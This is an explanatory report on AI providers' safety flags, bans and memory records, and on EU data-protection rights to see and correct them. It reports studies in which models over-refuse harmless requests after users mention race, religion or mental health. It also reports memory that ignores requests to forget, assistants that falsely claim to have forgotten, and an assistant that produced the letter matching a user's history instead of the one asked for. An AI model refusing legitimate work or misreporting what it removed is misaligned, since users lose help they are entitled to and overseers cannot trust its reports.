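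OpenAI is harder to assess. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but not for bans, appeals or reversals. The page links to separate reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but the section describes training, quality checks and a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test. Without the starting point, readers can't tell how often the model was wrong before or after.

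OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "suspension", so counting every suspension in the detailed data as a lockout would overstate how many people lost access.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Anthropic's latest figures don't provide a sound basis for estimating what share of its bans were wrong. Applying the 10.6% rate to all 11.4 million bans would mean about 1.2 million were mistaken, while dividing the 42,000 reversals by all the bans gives an error rate below 0.4%. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 30.

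Both methods need an assumption about the roughly 96% of banned accounts that didn't appeal. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal because they feel wronged, in which case the overturn rate would overestimate the error rate among everyone else. But it would be an underestimate if casual users move to another assistant while determined rule-breakers appeal, which may also happen. Anthropic also requires people to log in to the banned account to use the appeal form, which excludes anyone who no longer can.

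Many banned accounts may not belong to individual people. Spammers and fraudsters can register accounts in bulk with software, and they may not bother to appeal bans. If 90% of the bans hit such accounts and none were appealed, the remaining 1.14 million users would have filed all 398,000 appeals, and their appeal rate would be about 35% instead of 3.5%. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would confirm or rule this out.

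An unsuccessful appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was right, since a reviewer can repeat the original mistake. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or fine-tuned to detect violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If the company also used Claude to screen appeals, Claude could misunderstand a case the same way twice. A successful appeal, on the other hand, may depend on evidence that nobody had at the time of the ban, as Powell pointed out about disability claims.

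These problems also make it hard to compare companies. The European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, but a higher reversal rate could come from worse decisions or fairer appeals.

### The audit that would measure error

A provider could measure wrongful flags by having people review a random sample of flagged accounts, whether or not their owners had appealed. The reviewers shouldn't know what the system decided. Mixing in some unflagged accounts would help, because a reviewer who knows that every account was flagged may presume guilt. The provider should sample each type of flag separately and exclude accounts created by software, so that millions of easy cases don't hide a high error rate among real people.

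The sample needn't be large. If reviewers examined 1,000 flagged accounts and found that 100 of the flags were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about two percentage points. Measuring how many dangerous users the detector misses is much harder. In the example of 100 million users, only about 1 in every 100,000 unflagged users is dangerous, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably include no dangerous ones.

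Haq and Saldías (2026) ran an audit of this type in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They used a list of key phrases to detect when AI models refused a request, then checked a random sample of 504 responses by hand. The phrase list had flagged no compliant responses in the sample and had missed an average of 2.5 refusals. Their task was easier than a provider's, because a person can recognize a refusal by reading it but can't tell the novelist's intent from her questions.

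An audit of safety records would therefore have to let reviewers answer "can't tell" and ask some of the users for an explanation. To give auditors cases with known answers, a provider could also recruit novelists, toxicologists and security testers whose work it had verified, let them use the assistant normally, and count how many were flagged.

OpenAI may already have some of the necessary data. In its 2024 report, the company described human raters who periodically check the output of its automated systems, but it didn't include their results in that description.

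### People whose ordinary work looks dangerous

The average error rate can be low even if the rate for a small group is very high. Suppose that 100,000 of the 100 million users are crime writers, toxicologists or penetration testers, and that the detector wrongly flags half of them. They would account for 50,000 of the 99,990 false flags. The rate for all other harmless users would be about 0.05%, so someone in one of these jobs would be about 1,000 times as likely to get a false flag.

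There is little evidence on how often this happens to real professionals. In a personal blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan collects at least ten complaints from April to July 2026 about false cybersecurity flags in OpenAI's coding agent. Several involve security or infrastructure work. Complaints can show that a problem exists, but we can't calculate how often it occurs because nobody knows how many security professionals used the tool without trouble.

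### Adults in teen mode

Far more users are under 18 than are planning a murder, so the error calculation for age prediction is different. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week and that OpenAI's system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. An adult locksmith would be affected by the opposite error, adults classified as minors, and OpenAI didn't give a rate for it when it announced the system.

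Suppose ChatGPT also had 900 million adult users and the model misclassified 5% of them. It would correctly restrict 88 million minors and wrongly restrict 45 million adults. About two-thirds of the flags would be correct, compared with 8% for dangerous users, but 450 times as many people would be wrongly flagged.

Reports confirm that age-detection systems mistake adults for minors, but not how often. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers whom ChatGPT put in teen mode, some of whom objected to uploading a selfie to get out. YouTube's age system has made the same mistake, according to an OECD incident entry, *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (2025).

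When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to teen settings, so more of the errors fall on adults and fewer on minors. This is easier to defend for adults who can verify their age than for those whose accounts OpenAI excludes from verification.

### Dialect and identity

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews older research that found classifiers treated some groups' language as more offensive. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Human labeling of the training data was part of the cause, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

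A gap of that size in labels on messages can become a larger gap in flags on people. Suppose a provider flags anyone who collects three labels in 1,000 messages. A user whose harmless messages each have a 0.1% chance of a false label has about an 8% chance of being flagged. If another user's chance per message is twice as high, at 0.2%, that user's chance of being flagged is about four times as high, at 32%.

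Newer evidence is more mixed. When Wang and Song inserted the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, into otherwise identical sentences, the differences in false positives largely disappeared. The remaining differences in the full test came from slurs that group members have reclaimed, which the test includes for only some groups. This is good news for people who merely mention a group, but less so for people who use reclaimed slurs about themselves.

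In the same experiment, two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A user who was abusive about women could therefore avoid a flag that the same words about another group would have triggered.

Wang and Song varied the group mentioned in the sentence but not the writer's dialect, so their result doesn't settle whether dialect still matters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators and found that rewriting a prompt in some dialects changed the filters' error rates much more than a comparable number of typos did. One dialect had almost no effect, which suggests the filters were reacting to particular features of language rather than to unfamiliar language in general.

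Identity words can also trigger refusals. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a version of Llama 3 refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the highest refusal rates for requests that named Jews or Muslims and the lowest for those that named Taoists. Such comparisons can mislead when some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a test, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* had to correct for. They also compare refusals by the group named in the request, which may not be the user's own.

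### What users reveal about themselves

Two experiments come closer to the situation of an assistant with memory, because they varied the information the model had about the user while keeping the task the same. Haq and Saldías had two models complete sentences from Wikipedia after a short introduction in which the user gave a race or nationality and a job in sales. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who identified as Black than one who identified as White. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused anyone, so the effect does not occur in every model.

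Most of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it. A provider that counted only outright refusals would have found 38 in the whole experiment, with White users receiving the most, and would have missed more than 1,700 evasions.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how disclosing a mental health condition affects refusals. With no information about the user, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of a set of harmless tasks. An introduction that mentioned an ordinary job and hobbies raised the figure to 38.1%, and adding "I have a mental health condition" raised it to 46.0%. More than half of the increase came from the ordinary details. Across all the models, the extra effect of the disclosure was usually modest and not always statistically significant.

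Both experiments placed the information directly in the prompt and did not use a real memory system or a persistent flag. But an assistant with memory could bring such a detail into many later conversations, and the user might never connect a refusal in June with something she mentioned in March.

### Nationality and the Russian passports

In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost their Claude accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport to verify their identity. One said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and its published policy restricts access by location and does not mention citizenship.

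The cause of the bans is unclear, and Anthropic hadn't commented when Meduza published the story. Some users with Chinese passports said they had passed the check, although China isn't a supported country either. If the accounts are accurate and the passports did prompt the bans, the system was treating citizenship as evidence of location, which is a mistake for people who have moved abroad.

A user in Georgia published the letter he received. It cited "a large number of signals" without naming any, and said staff had reviewed them "to confirm the system's findings". He couldn't tell whether his passport was one of the signals, so he didn't know whether to send Anthropic proof of where he lived or an explanation of something he had typed.

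## Can a flag be corrected when memory is copied and rewritten?

Suppose the novelist appeals, and a reviewer reads her publishing contract and agrees that the note about her is wrong. Whether this helps her depends on how many copies of the note exist and whether the software will write it again. An assistant's memory usually has several records, including some that a model generated from others, so deleting the one the reviewer can see may leave the rest in place.

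OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about how they store safety records. Most of the evidence therefore comes from personalization memory and from research systems.

### How an assistant's memory is built

Memory starts with the raw chats. A model extracts short facts from them, such as "User lives in Lyon", and may also keep a summary that it rewrites as new chats arrive. To make all this searchable, the software converts each item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The provider may also store scores, such as those that lead to flags.

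These records affect an answer when the software adds them to the model's prompt. In the simplest design, the software adds every stored memory to the prompt along with the user's new question. *PersistBench* (2026) attributes this design to many deployed systems. Other designs search the embeddings and add only the closest matches.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) published part of what ChatGPT had stored about him. It included his home town, his technical interests, his fondness for pelicans and a note that 7% of his recent messages were rated "bad interaction quality". He first noticed the memory feature when ChatGPT added a sign with his town's name to a picture of his dog.

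A model writes much of an assistant's memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Such systems use earlier memories when they write new ones, so an error in one memory can spread to others.

### One false sentence in several places

Suppose the novelist's provider stores its safety notes this way. Her chat about poisons results in the note "Possible intent to harm another person", and the software creates an embedding of it. A model later condenses the note to "User has shown an intent to harm someone", which drops "possible". After she asks about her father's tablets, the model merges the two subjects: "User asked about poisons that resemble heart failure and about her father's heart medication." That sentence is accurate, but it makes her look more dangerous than the original note did.

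Real memory systems make both kinds of error. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examined how they turn hearsay into confident facts. The products mem0 and LangMem recorded a woman's promotion to administrator and revised the record only if news of its reversal came in the same session. The novelist's explanation would come weeks later, in a different session. In a case from *MemTrace* (2026), mem0 overwrote its record of a man's visit to one car show with his visit to another.

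The note, the embedding and the summary can survive if the provider deletes the poison chat. If it deletes the summary but keeps the chat, the next update can recreate the summary, because the model will read the same questions and probably draw the same conclusion. Deleted text can also remain in backups and unused database space. *Forget the Lineage* found that one version of mem0 copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

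### What each deletion in ChatGPT removes

OpenAI's help article on memory acknowledges both problems for personalization memory.

| User's action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | The chat | A saved memory that ChatGPT created from it |
| Delete a saved memory | The memory | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Delete and turn off memory | The information shown in the memory summary | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if the user turns memory on again |
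| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Disconnect an app, such as Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that used the app's content |

To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the memory and the chat where she first shared it, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Doing all this changes her personalization memory but leaves her safety record as it was.

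Asking the assistant to forget is even less reliable. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) told ChatGPT to forget a fact, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot mentioned a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, because the chat history still contained it. Google's Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies can still contain the information. These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

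### How well memory systems update and forget

Several benchmarks measure failure rates. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems at each stage of handling memory, using long conversations written for 20 invented users, with nearly 15,000 facts marked for the systems to capture. In the shorter version of the test, no system scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it extracted, and five of the six missed more than half of the updates. Errors carried forward because a system couldn't update a fact it had never stored.

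MemOS was the best system at updating, with 62% of updates right. But it also stored 55% of the false statements that the assistant had made and the user had never confirmed, the worst result of any system measured. This is a concern for safety notes, which are also statements made by a model and not confirmed by the user.

In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) gave systems long lists of numbered facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones, and told them to trust the later entry. The best system, GPT-5-mini, answered 78% of direct questions correctly but only 28% of questions that required combining several facts. No other system in the main comparison exceeded 7% on the combined questions. A correct answer to "What do you remember about me?" is therefore weak evidence that a correction will affect the assistant's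 reasoning.

Newer models still have trouble forgetting. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 requests to forget something into 50 invented dialogues. They tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna with six memory systems and with a setup that gave the model the whole conversation. A request passed only if the information was gone, stayed hidden under several kinds of trick question, and left unrelated memories intact. No combination of model and setup passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

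That standard is strict, and the systems did much better at replacing a fact with a new one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time, although trick questions could usually bring back the old one. The simplest system could not delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as another message. If the novelist typed "forget that I asked about poisons" into such a system, she would add another mention of poisons to her record. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including a street address.

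Even completely deleting the original statement may not remove what it revealed. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied them. After they deleted each secret and everything derived from it, a model given the surviving evidence could still infer 85–99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages per secret, chosen by a model, lowered this to 39–76%. The assistants' own searches found the answers less often, so an assistant could seem to have forgotten a secret that could still be inferred from its memory.

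Correcting a flag is easier than keeping a secret in one respect, because the assistant can remember the novelist's questions as long as it stops treating them as evidence that she is dangerous. An added explanation may help. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false details in an assistant's memory and found that 80% remained at the end of the dialogue. The false details raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the memory held no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. The experiment was small and didn't involve safety notes, but it suggests that adding a record of her book could achieve much of what a deletion would.

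### How a stored note changes later answers

OpenAI tested its safety summaries on risky conversations, so evidence about their effect on harmless users has to come from elsewhere. In a smaller follow-up to the experiment on mental health disclosure, Yildirim tested three models with a sentence about a physical disability or a chronic illness in place of the disclosure. The effect didn't consistently recur. A note's specific content may therefore matter more than the fact that it mentions the user's health.

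Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) collects public reports of assistants that let a user's history override a current request. One assistant cited an earlier remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical task. An engineering student reported that an assistant refused to help choose parts for an aerospace project while the student was logged in, but gave detailed help when the student was signed out. A stored note could have caused the difference, but Yang treats the cause as unresolved. Answers also vary by chance, so a single comparison can't establish the cause.

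Users may not notice such an effect. Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people. Some of them asked for a cancellation letter but received a suspension letter, which fitted their earlier conversations better. Of this group, 75% sent the letter, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel. A provider that waits for complaints will therefore miss some of the harm its notes cause.

### What a working correction needs

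To correct a flag properly, a provider has to know where it came from, remove everything derived from it, prevent the software from re-creating it, and confirm the result to the user. The legal right to rectification would have little practical effect without these steps.

Each flag should list the messages, scores and earlier notes that produced it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared memories that kept their sources with memories that kept only a conclusion. When the conclusion was wrong, a model with the sources could work out the right answer after even a vague correction, while a model without them never did. Sources also protected against some false corrections, such as when a user blamed the wrong part of a calculation. This protection matters for safety because a poisoner may dispute an accurate flag.

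**Deletion of everything derived from the flag.** Ohrimenko's proposed system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model had in front of it when it wrote each reply. The set of messages to delete along with a message *m* is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ written with *m* in its context.

The system deletes *m*, every reply that could have drawn on it, every reply that could have drawn on those, and so on. If each reply draws on the whole conversation, deleting one early message also deletes nearly everything after it, so DeLLM gives the model only the most relevant messages. In the novelist's case, the deletion should start from the false note rather than the chat, which is an accurate record of what she asked.

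Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave an assistant a secret, let the system copy it into a summary, and deleted the original message. A small model still recovered the secret in about two-thirds of cases. When the system also deleted every summary that drew on the message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, the model never recovered the secret. But the test system had a complete list of each summary's sources. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on assistants with memory, the usual methods of forgetting don't reach derived copies.

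Saleh and colleagues also tried a filter that stored a coded fingerprint of the deleted secret and blocked any attempt to save it again. The fingerprint matched only the exact text, so a paraphrase would get through. Preventing a deleted flag from being re-created needs a broader marker, because a model can describe the same suspicion in many ways. The marker could list the novelist's poison questions, state that a reviewer accepted her explanation, and bar the software from inferring violent intent from those messages again. US law has a similar rule against putting deleted items back in a credit file.

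The marker shouldn't block a flag based on new evidence, or a poisoner who had fooled one reviewer could never be flagged again. It should also take effect before a model writes the next note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied assistants that save claims they should have questioned. One strong instruction given when the assistants wrote their notes worked as well as two later rounds of correction, which left about three-quarters of the saved claims in the notes.

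The provider should check the stored records before telling the user that a flag has been corrected, since an assistant may claim to have forgotten something that it later repeats. The confirmation should list what the provider removed or rebuilt, what remains in logs or backups and until when, and whether any restriction is still active. The provider could also rerun the request that went wrong. If the assistant still won't discuss the father's tablets, a copy of the note may have survived.

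### Stored records and trained models

All these steps involve editing stored records, which is much easier than removing information from a trained model. A model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Removing one person's data from them, called machine unlearning, is a separate research problem. Ohrimenko points out that an ordinary chat doesn't change the weights, because the software stores the messages separately and gives them to the model as text. A provider therefore can't justify refusing to correct an account's flag by saying that models are hard to edit.

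A wrong flag can still have effects later through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves on the setting that allows it. If a provider trained its next classifier on the novelist's questions with the label "violent intent", correcting her account wouldn't change that classifier. The provider could at least fix the label before training another one.

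### A withdrawn warning and a locked account

Corrections can also fail because they don't reach every system that acts on a flag. In an undated post on OpenAI's user forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student in AI security reports that research prompts triggered a "Cyber Abuse" flag and that OpenAI deactivated the account. The student says a staff member reviewed the work some hours later and wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account," but that the account stayed locked and further emails got no answer. Support promised to investigate through a private ticket and closed the thread, so the outcome isn't public.

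This is one person's unverified account. The student blames a software fault in which an automated "final decision" overrode the human one. OpenAI may instead have treated the warning and the deactivation as separate decisions, each with its own appeal. If both came from the same prompts, the reviewer could have seen from a record of their source that withdrawing the warning also removed the reason for the deactivation.

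## What rights does data protection law already give?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over information about them whether or not a company offers an appeal. Its duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) names a Dublin company as the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a San Francisco company for users in Britain. The policy lists rights to see, correct and delete data, and to restrict or object to their use. It does not list the right that may matter most to a flagged user, the protection against automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

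The leading cases are about an exam, credit scores, a newsletter and Uber drivers, so applying them to the crime novelist's safety note requires some reasoning by analogy.

### Does a suspicion count as personal data?

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the professional body that ran it for his exam script. The body refused because it didn't consider the script personal data, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. The definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect.

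The novelist's note meets all three of these alternative tests. It describes her, the provider wrote it to assess her, and it changes the answers she gets. The provider could cite *YS* (2014), in which the Court held that the facts about the applicant in an immigration file were personal data but the legal analysis itself was not. That ruling might exclude general reasoning about how to apply a policy on violence, but it would hardly exclude a sentence about what she may intend to do.

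A note about self-harm has extra protection as health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR allows companies to use only under a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers sensitive facts that a reader can infer, so a provider couldn't easily avoid the rule by writing that a user "seemed hopeless" instead of naming an illness.

The chemistry student whose safety identifier OpenAI blocked is in a weaker position, because OpenAI holds only a hashed code. It could argue that a code it can't trace to anyone isn't personal data when OpenAI holds it. In a 2025 case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the people they describe. The student could reply that OpenAI uses the code to single out one person, and that anyone with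 the email address and the hashing method can reproduce it.

OpenAI's policy also excludes content that the company processes for API customers, so the student would have to go to the makers of the study app, who can't lift the block. OpenAI decides whom to block and why, so it is probably a controller for that decision, whatever its role in answering the chemistry questions.

### What can a user find out?

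Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a user to a copy of her data and to be told what it is used for, where it came from, who receives it and how long the provider plans to keep it. The provider normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. The user should ask for safety summaries, classifier scores and account restrictions by name, because an ordinary export of her chats may not include them.

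To see a flag under the GDPR, a user has to ask for her data. The GDPR requires companies to explain in general terms how they use data, usually in a privacy policy, but it doesn't require them to notify a user each time they write a note about her. A user who doesn't suspect a flag has no particular reason to make a request.

A user doesn't have to justify a request for a copy of their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted dental records to pursue a claim against the dentist, and the Court held that the patient could have a free first copy without giving a reason.

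*Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24, 2026) limits the right to access one's own data. A man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and requested his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing online reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000. According to the press release *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026), the Court held that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person was trying to manufacture a claim rather than check how it used the data. A record of similar claims can count as evidence. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) adds that such a record needs support from other material and that companies must judge each request separately.

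A user who makes a request because her assistant has become evasive is using the right for its intended purpose. The case is harder when someone sends a request after every few prompts to learn which ones trigger a flag. That person is trying to evade detection, not to provoke a refusal and claim money, so *Brillen Rottler* doesn't settle this case. The provider might instead rely on the GDPR's existing exception for repetitive requests.

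If a provider wrongly refuses a request, the user can seek compensation. Her uncertainty about what the company holds can count as damage, but she has to prove that she actually suffered it, and just saying she was worried isn't enough.

### Trade secrets and detection methods

Providers are more likely to object that disclosure would reveal how their detectors work. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency claimed this was a trade secret.

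The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. The agency might satisfy its duty to explain by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. If it believed an answer would expose a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

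For the novelist, such an explanation might be that her questions about undetectable poisons led to the note and that mentioning her book would have prevented it. That is about all she needs, and it reveals little about the classifier. But Article 15 guarantees an explanation of the logic only for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so her right to one depends on how serious the note's effects are.

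A provider may also claim that disclosure would help criminals. The GDPR lets national legislatures restrict the right of access to prevent crime, but a company can't create that exception for itself. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 restricts users' rights where necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime, so OpenAI Ireland could try to rely on it. The proportionality test makes it easier to justify withholding a detection threshold than withholding every safety note from every user.

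### Can an inference about intent be inaccurate?

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate given the purpose for which a company uses it. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

*Nowak* shows that whether data is accurate depends on why it was collected. A candidate can't use Article 16 to correct a wrong exam answer, because the script exists to record what he knew on the day. But the Court said the data could be inaccurate if, for example, someone mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost some of the pages, or recorded comments that didn't match the examiner's evaluation.

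A provider could compare the novelist's note to the examiner's comments and argue that the note accurately records the model's assessment that she might be planning violence, even if that assessment was wrong. The word "possible" in the note strengthens this argument.

The comparison with an exam script is weaker for a note that remains in use. An exam script records a performance on one day, whereas a safety note affects how a model treats a person weeks later. Judged by that purpose, a note that wrongly indicates danger is inaccurate. A court might still distinguish "Possible intent to harm another person" from the later summary, "User has shown an intent to harm someone," which is a false factual claim.

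The novelist can avoid much of this argument by asking for completion instead. Article 16 lets her add a supplementary statement, such as one explaining that the questions were research for a novel and that she has supplied the contract. The provider can hardly deny that this is relevant to the note's purpose. But the right would be of little use if the model never read the addition or kept giving more weight to the original suspicion.

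The provider can ask for proof, within limits. *Deldits* (2025) concerned a refugee whose registered gender Hungary refused to correct without evidence of surgery. The Court held that authorities may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that they can reasonably expect a person to provide, but not for proof of surgery. By analogy, a provider could ask the novelist for a contract or a draft, but not for proof that she would never hurt anyone.

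OpenAI promises to consider requests to correct false statements that ChatGPT generates about people, subject to "the technical capabilities of our models". The software stores safety notes outside the model, so this limit doesn't justify refusing to correct one.

Under the duty of accuracy, the provider must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if nobody has complained, and must be able to show that it has complied. A company that had never checked a random sample of its flags would find it difficult to show this.

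### Suspending a flag during a dispute

The right in Article 18 may be the most useful one during an appeal. When a person disputes the accuracy of their data, the company may keep storing it, but generally can't use it without the person's consent for as long as the company needs to check it. If the novelist disputes her note, the assistant should therefore stop taking it into account while the provider investigates.

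The three exceptions are for legal claims, important public interests and the protection of another person's rights. A provider would invoke the third for almost any note about violence, because otherwise someone planning a poisoning could switch off the safeguard by disputing the note. This argument for keeping a note active is strong when the note names a likely victim. It is weaker when the only evidence is a set of general questions about poisons, and weaker still when the flag only adds a delay to every request.

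If a user disputes an age estimate of 16, suspending the estimate could mean giving adult content to a child. OpenAI could argue that child protection is an important public interest. A quick age check would help a misclassified adult more than a long argument about Article 18.

### Objecting to a flag

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a user can object to certain uses of her data for reasons related to her particular situation. The provider must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, so she doesn't have to prove that a flag is false.

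The right to object under Article 21 depends on the provider's legal basis for using the data. According to its policy, OpenAI uses data to prevent misuse and estimate ages on the basis of legal obligations where they exist, and otherwise mostly on the basis of *legitimate interests*, which requires weighing the company's interests against the user's. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests but not to processing that a law requires. They also cannot object when OpenAI relies on protecting someone's vital interests, as it does for some emergency uses, such as safety alerts about teenagers.

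Preventing murder is a compelling reason to keep safety records in general, but it becomes a weak reason to keep using the note about the novelist once a reviewer has accepted her contract as evidence. A fraudster who opened 50 accounts and objects to being banned has a much weaker case.

### Keeping data longer than their purpose justifies

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their data erased when the company no longer needs it, when they successfully object to its use, or when its use is unlawful. It has exceptions, such as for legal obligations and legal claims, but no general exception for safety. A provider would therefore probably argue that it still needs the flag to prevent abuse.

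Two German cases on debt discharge (C-26/22 and C-64/22, 2023) tested a similar argument. Courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public insolvency register deleted records of such discharges after six months, but SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, kept copies for three years under an industry code of conduct. SCHUFA refused to delete them earlier because it considered them useful to lenders.

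The Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA. German law limited publication to six months to give people a fresh start, and after that their interests outweighed those of lenders. Keeping the copies longer was unlawful, even if the code of conduct allowed it. The two people were entitled to have the copies erased without undue delay.

The ruling suggests that a provider can't justify a long retention period just by citing its own policy or an industry standard, though it doesn't give flagged users a fixed period, because no public register sets a time limit for safety notes. The justification matters most when a provider has lifted a restriction but still keeps the scores behind it, because it then needs another purpose for them. Improving a detector might be one, though a copy without the user's identity could often serve that purpose.

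### When is a flag an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition with exceptions, so a company must comply even if nobody complains.

In SCHUFA's other case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. Had the Court agreed, the applicant couldn't have got the score explained, since the lender couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have had to. The ruling would count against a provider who argued that a score is only an input to a later decision.

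The closest parallel is a warning from OpenAI that leads an app to cut off one of its customers. If the app's makers rely heavily on OpenAI's judgment, that judgment may itself count as the decision. When the same provider writes the flag and acts on it, the two steps are less separate, and a user can challenge them together.

Human involvement exempts a decision from Article 22 only if the involvement is real. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and claimed that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower Dutch court accepted that claim in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, and that losing access to the app significantly affected the drivers. Uber had to explain its decisions in enough detail for the drivers to judge whether to contest them.

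OpenAI uses trained staff to assess accounts flagged for violence, and Anthropic told the banned user in Georgia that staff had reviewed the signals about him. Under the Uber ruling, a court would ask what those staff read, how long they spent, and whether they could disagree with the system and sometimes did. Many smaller restrictions, such as rerouting a request to a weaker model, probably involve no human.

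### Which effects are significant enough?

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment. Under EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, significance depends on whether a decision affects someone's circumstances, behavior or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person or discriminates against them. The sum involved can be small, since the *Dun & Bradstreet* case proceeded on the basis that refusing a €10-a-month phone contract was serious enough.

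A Dutch case about the social network X is closer to an assistant's hidden restrictions. X had made privacy researcher Danny Mekić's account harder to find after an automated system flagged one of his posts. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this had significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for work, even though he had kept his account throughout. The same reasoning could help a user whose assistant still works, but less well.

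Most users would lose an argument that slower service affects them significantly. A few seconds' delay doesn't change anyone's circumstances, the check that causes it is temporary, and in June an OpenAI user could switch to a model without the check. A penetration tester has a better case if her ordinary work keeps renewing the check and the delays make her lose paid hours. In another Uber ruling from April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated automated ride allocation as significant because it affected drivers' earnings. The tester's case is weaker than theirs because the drivers depended on Uber for those rides, while she can probably use a competitor's tool.

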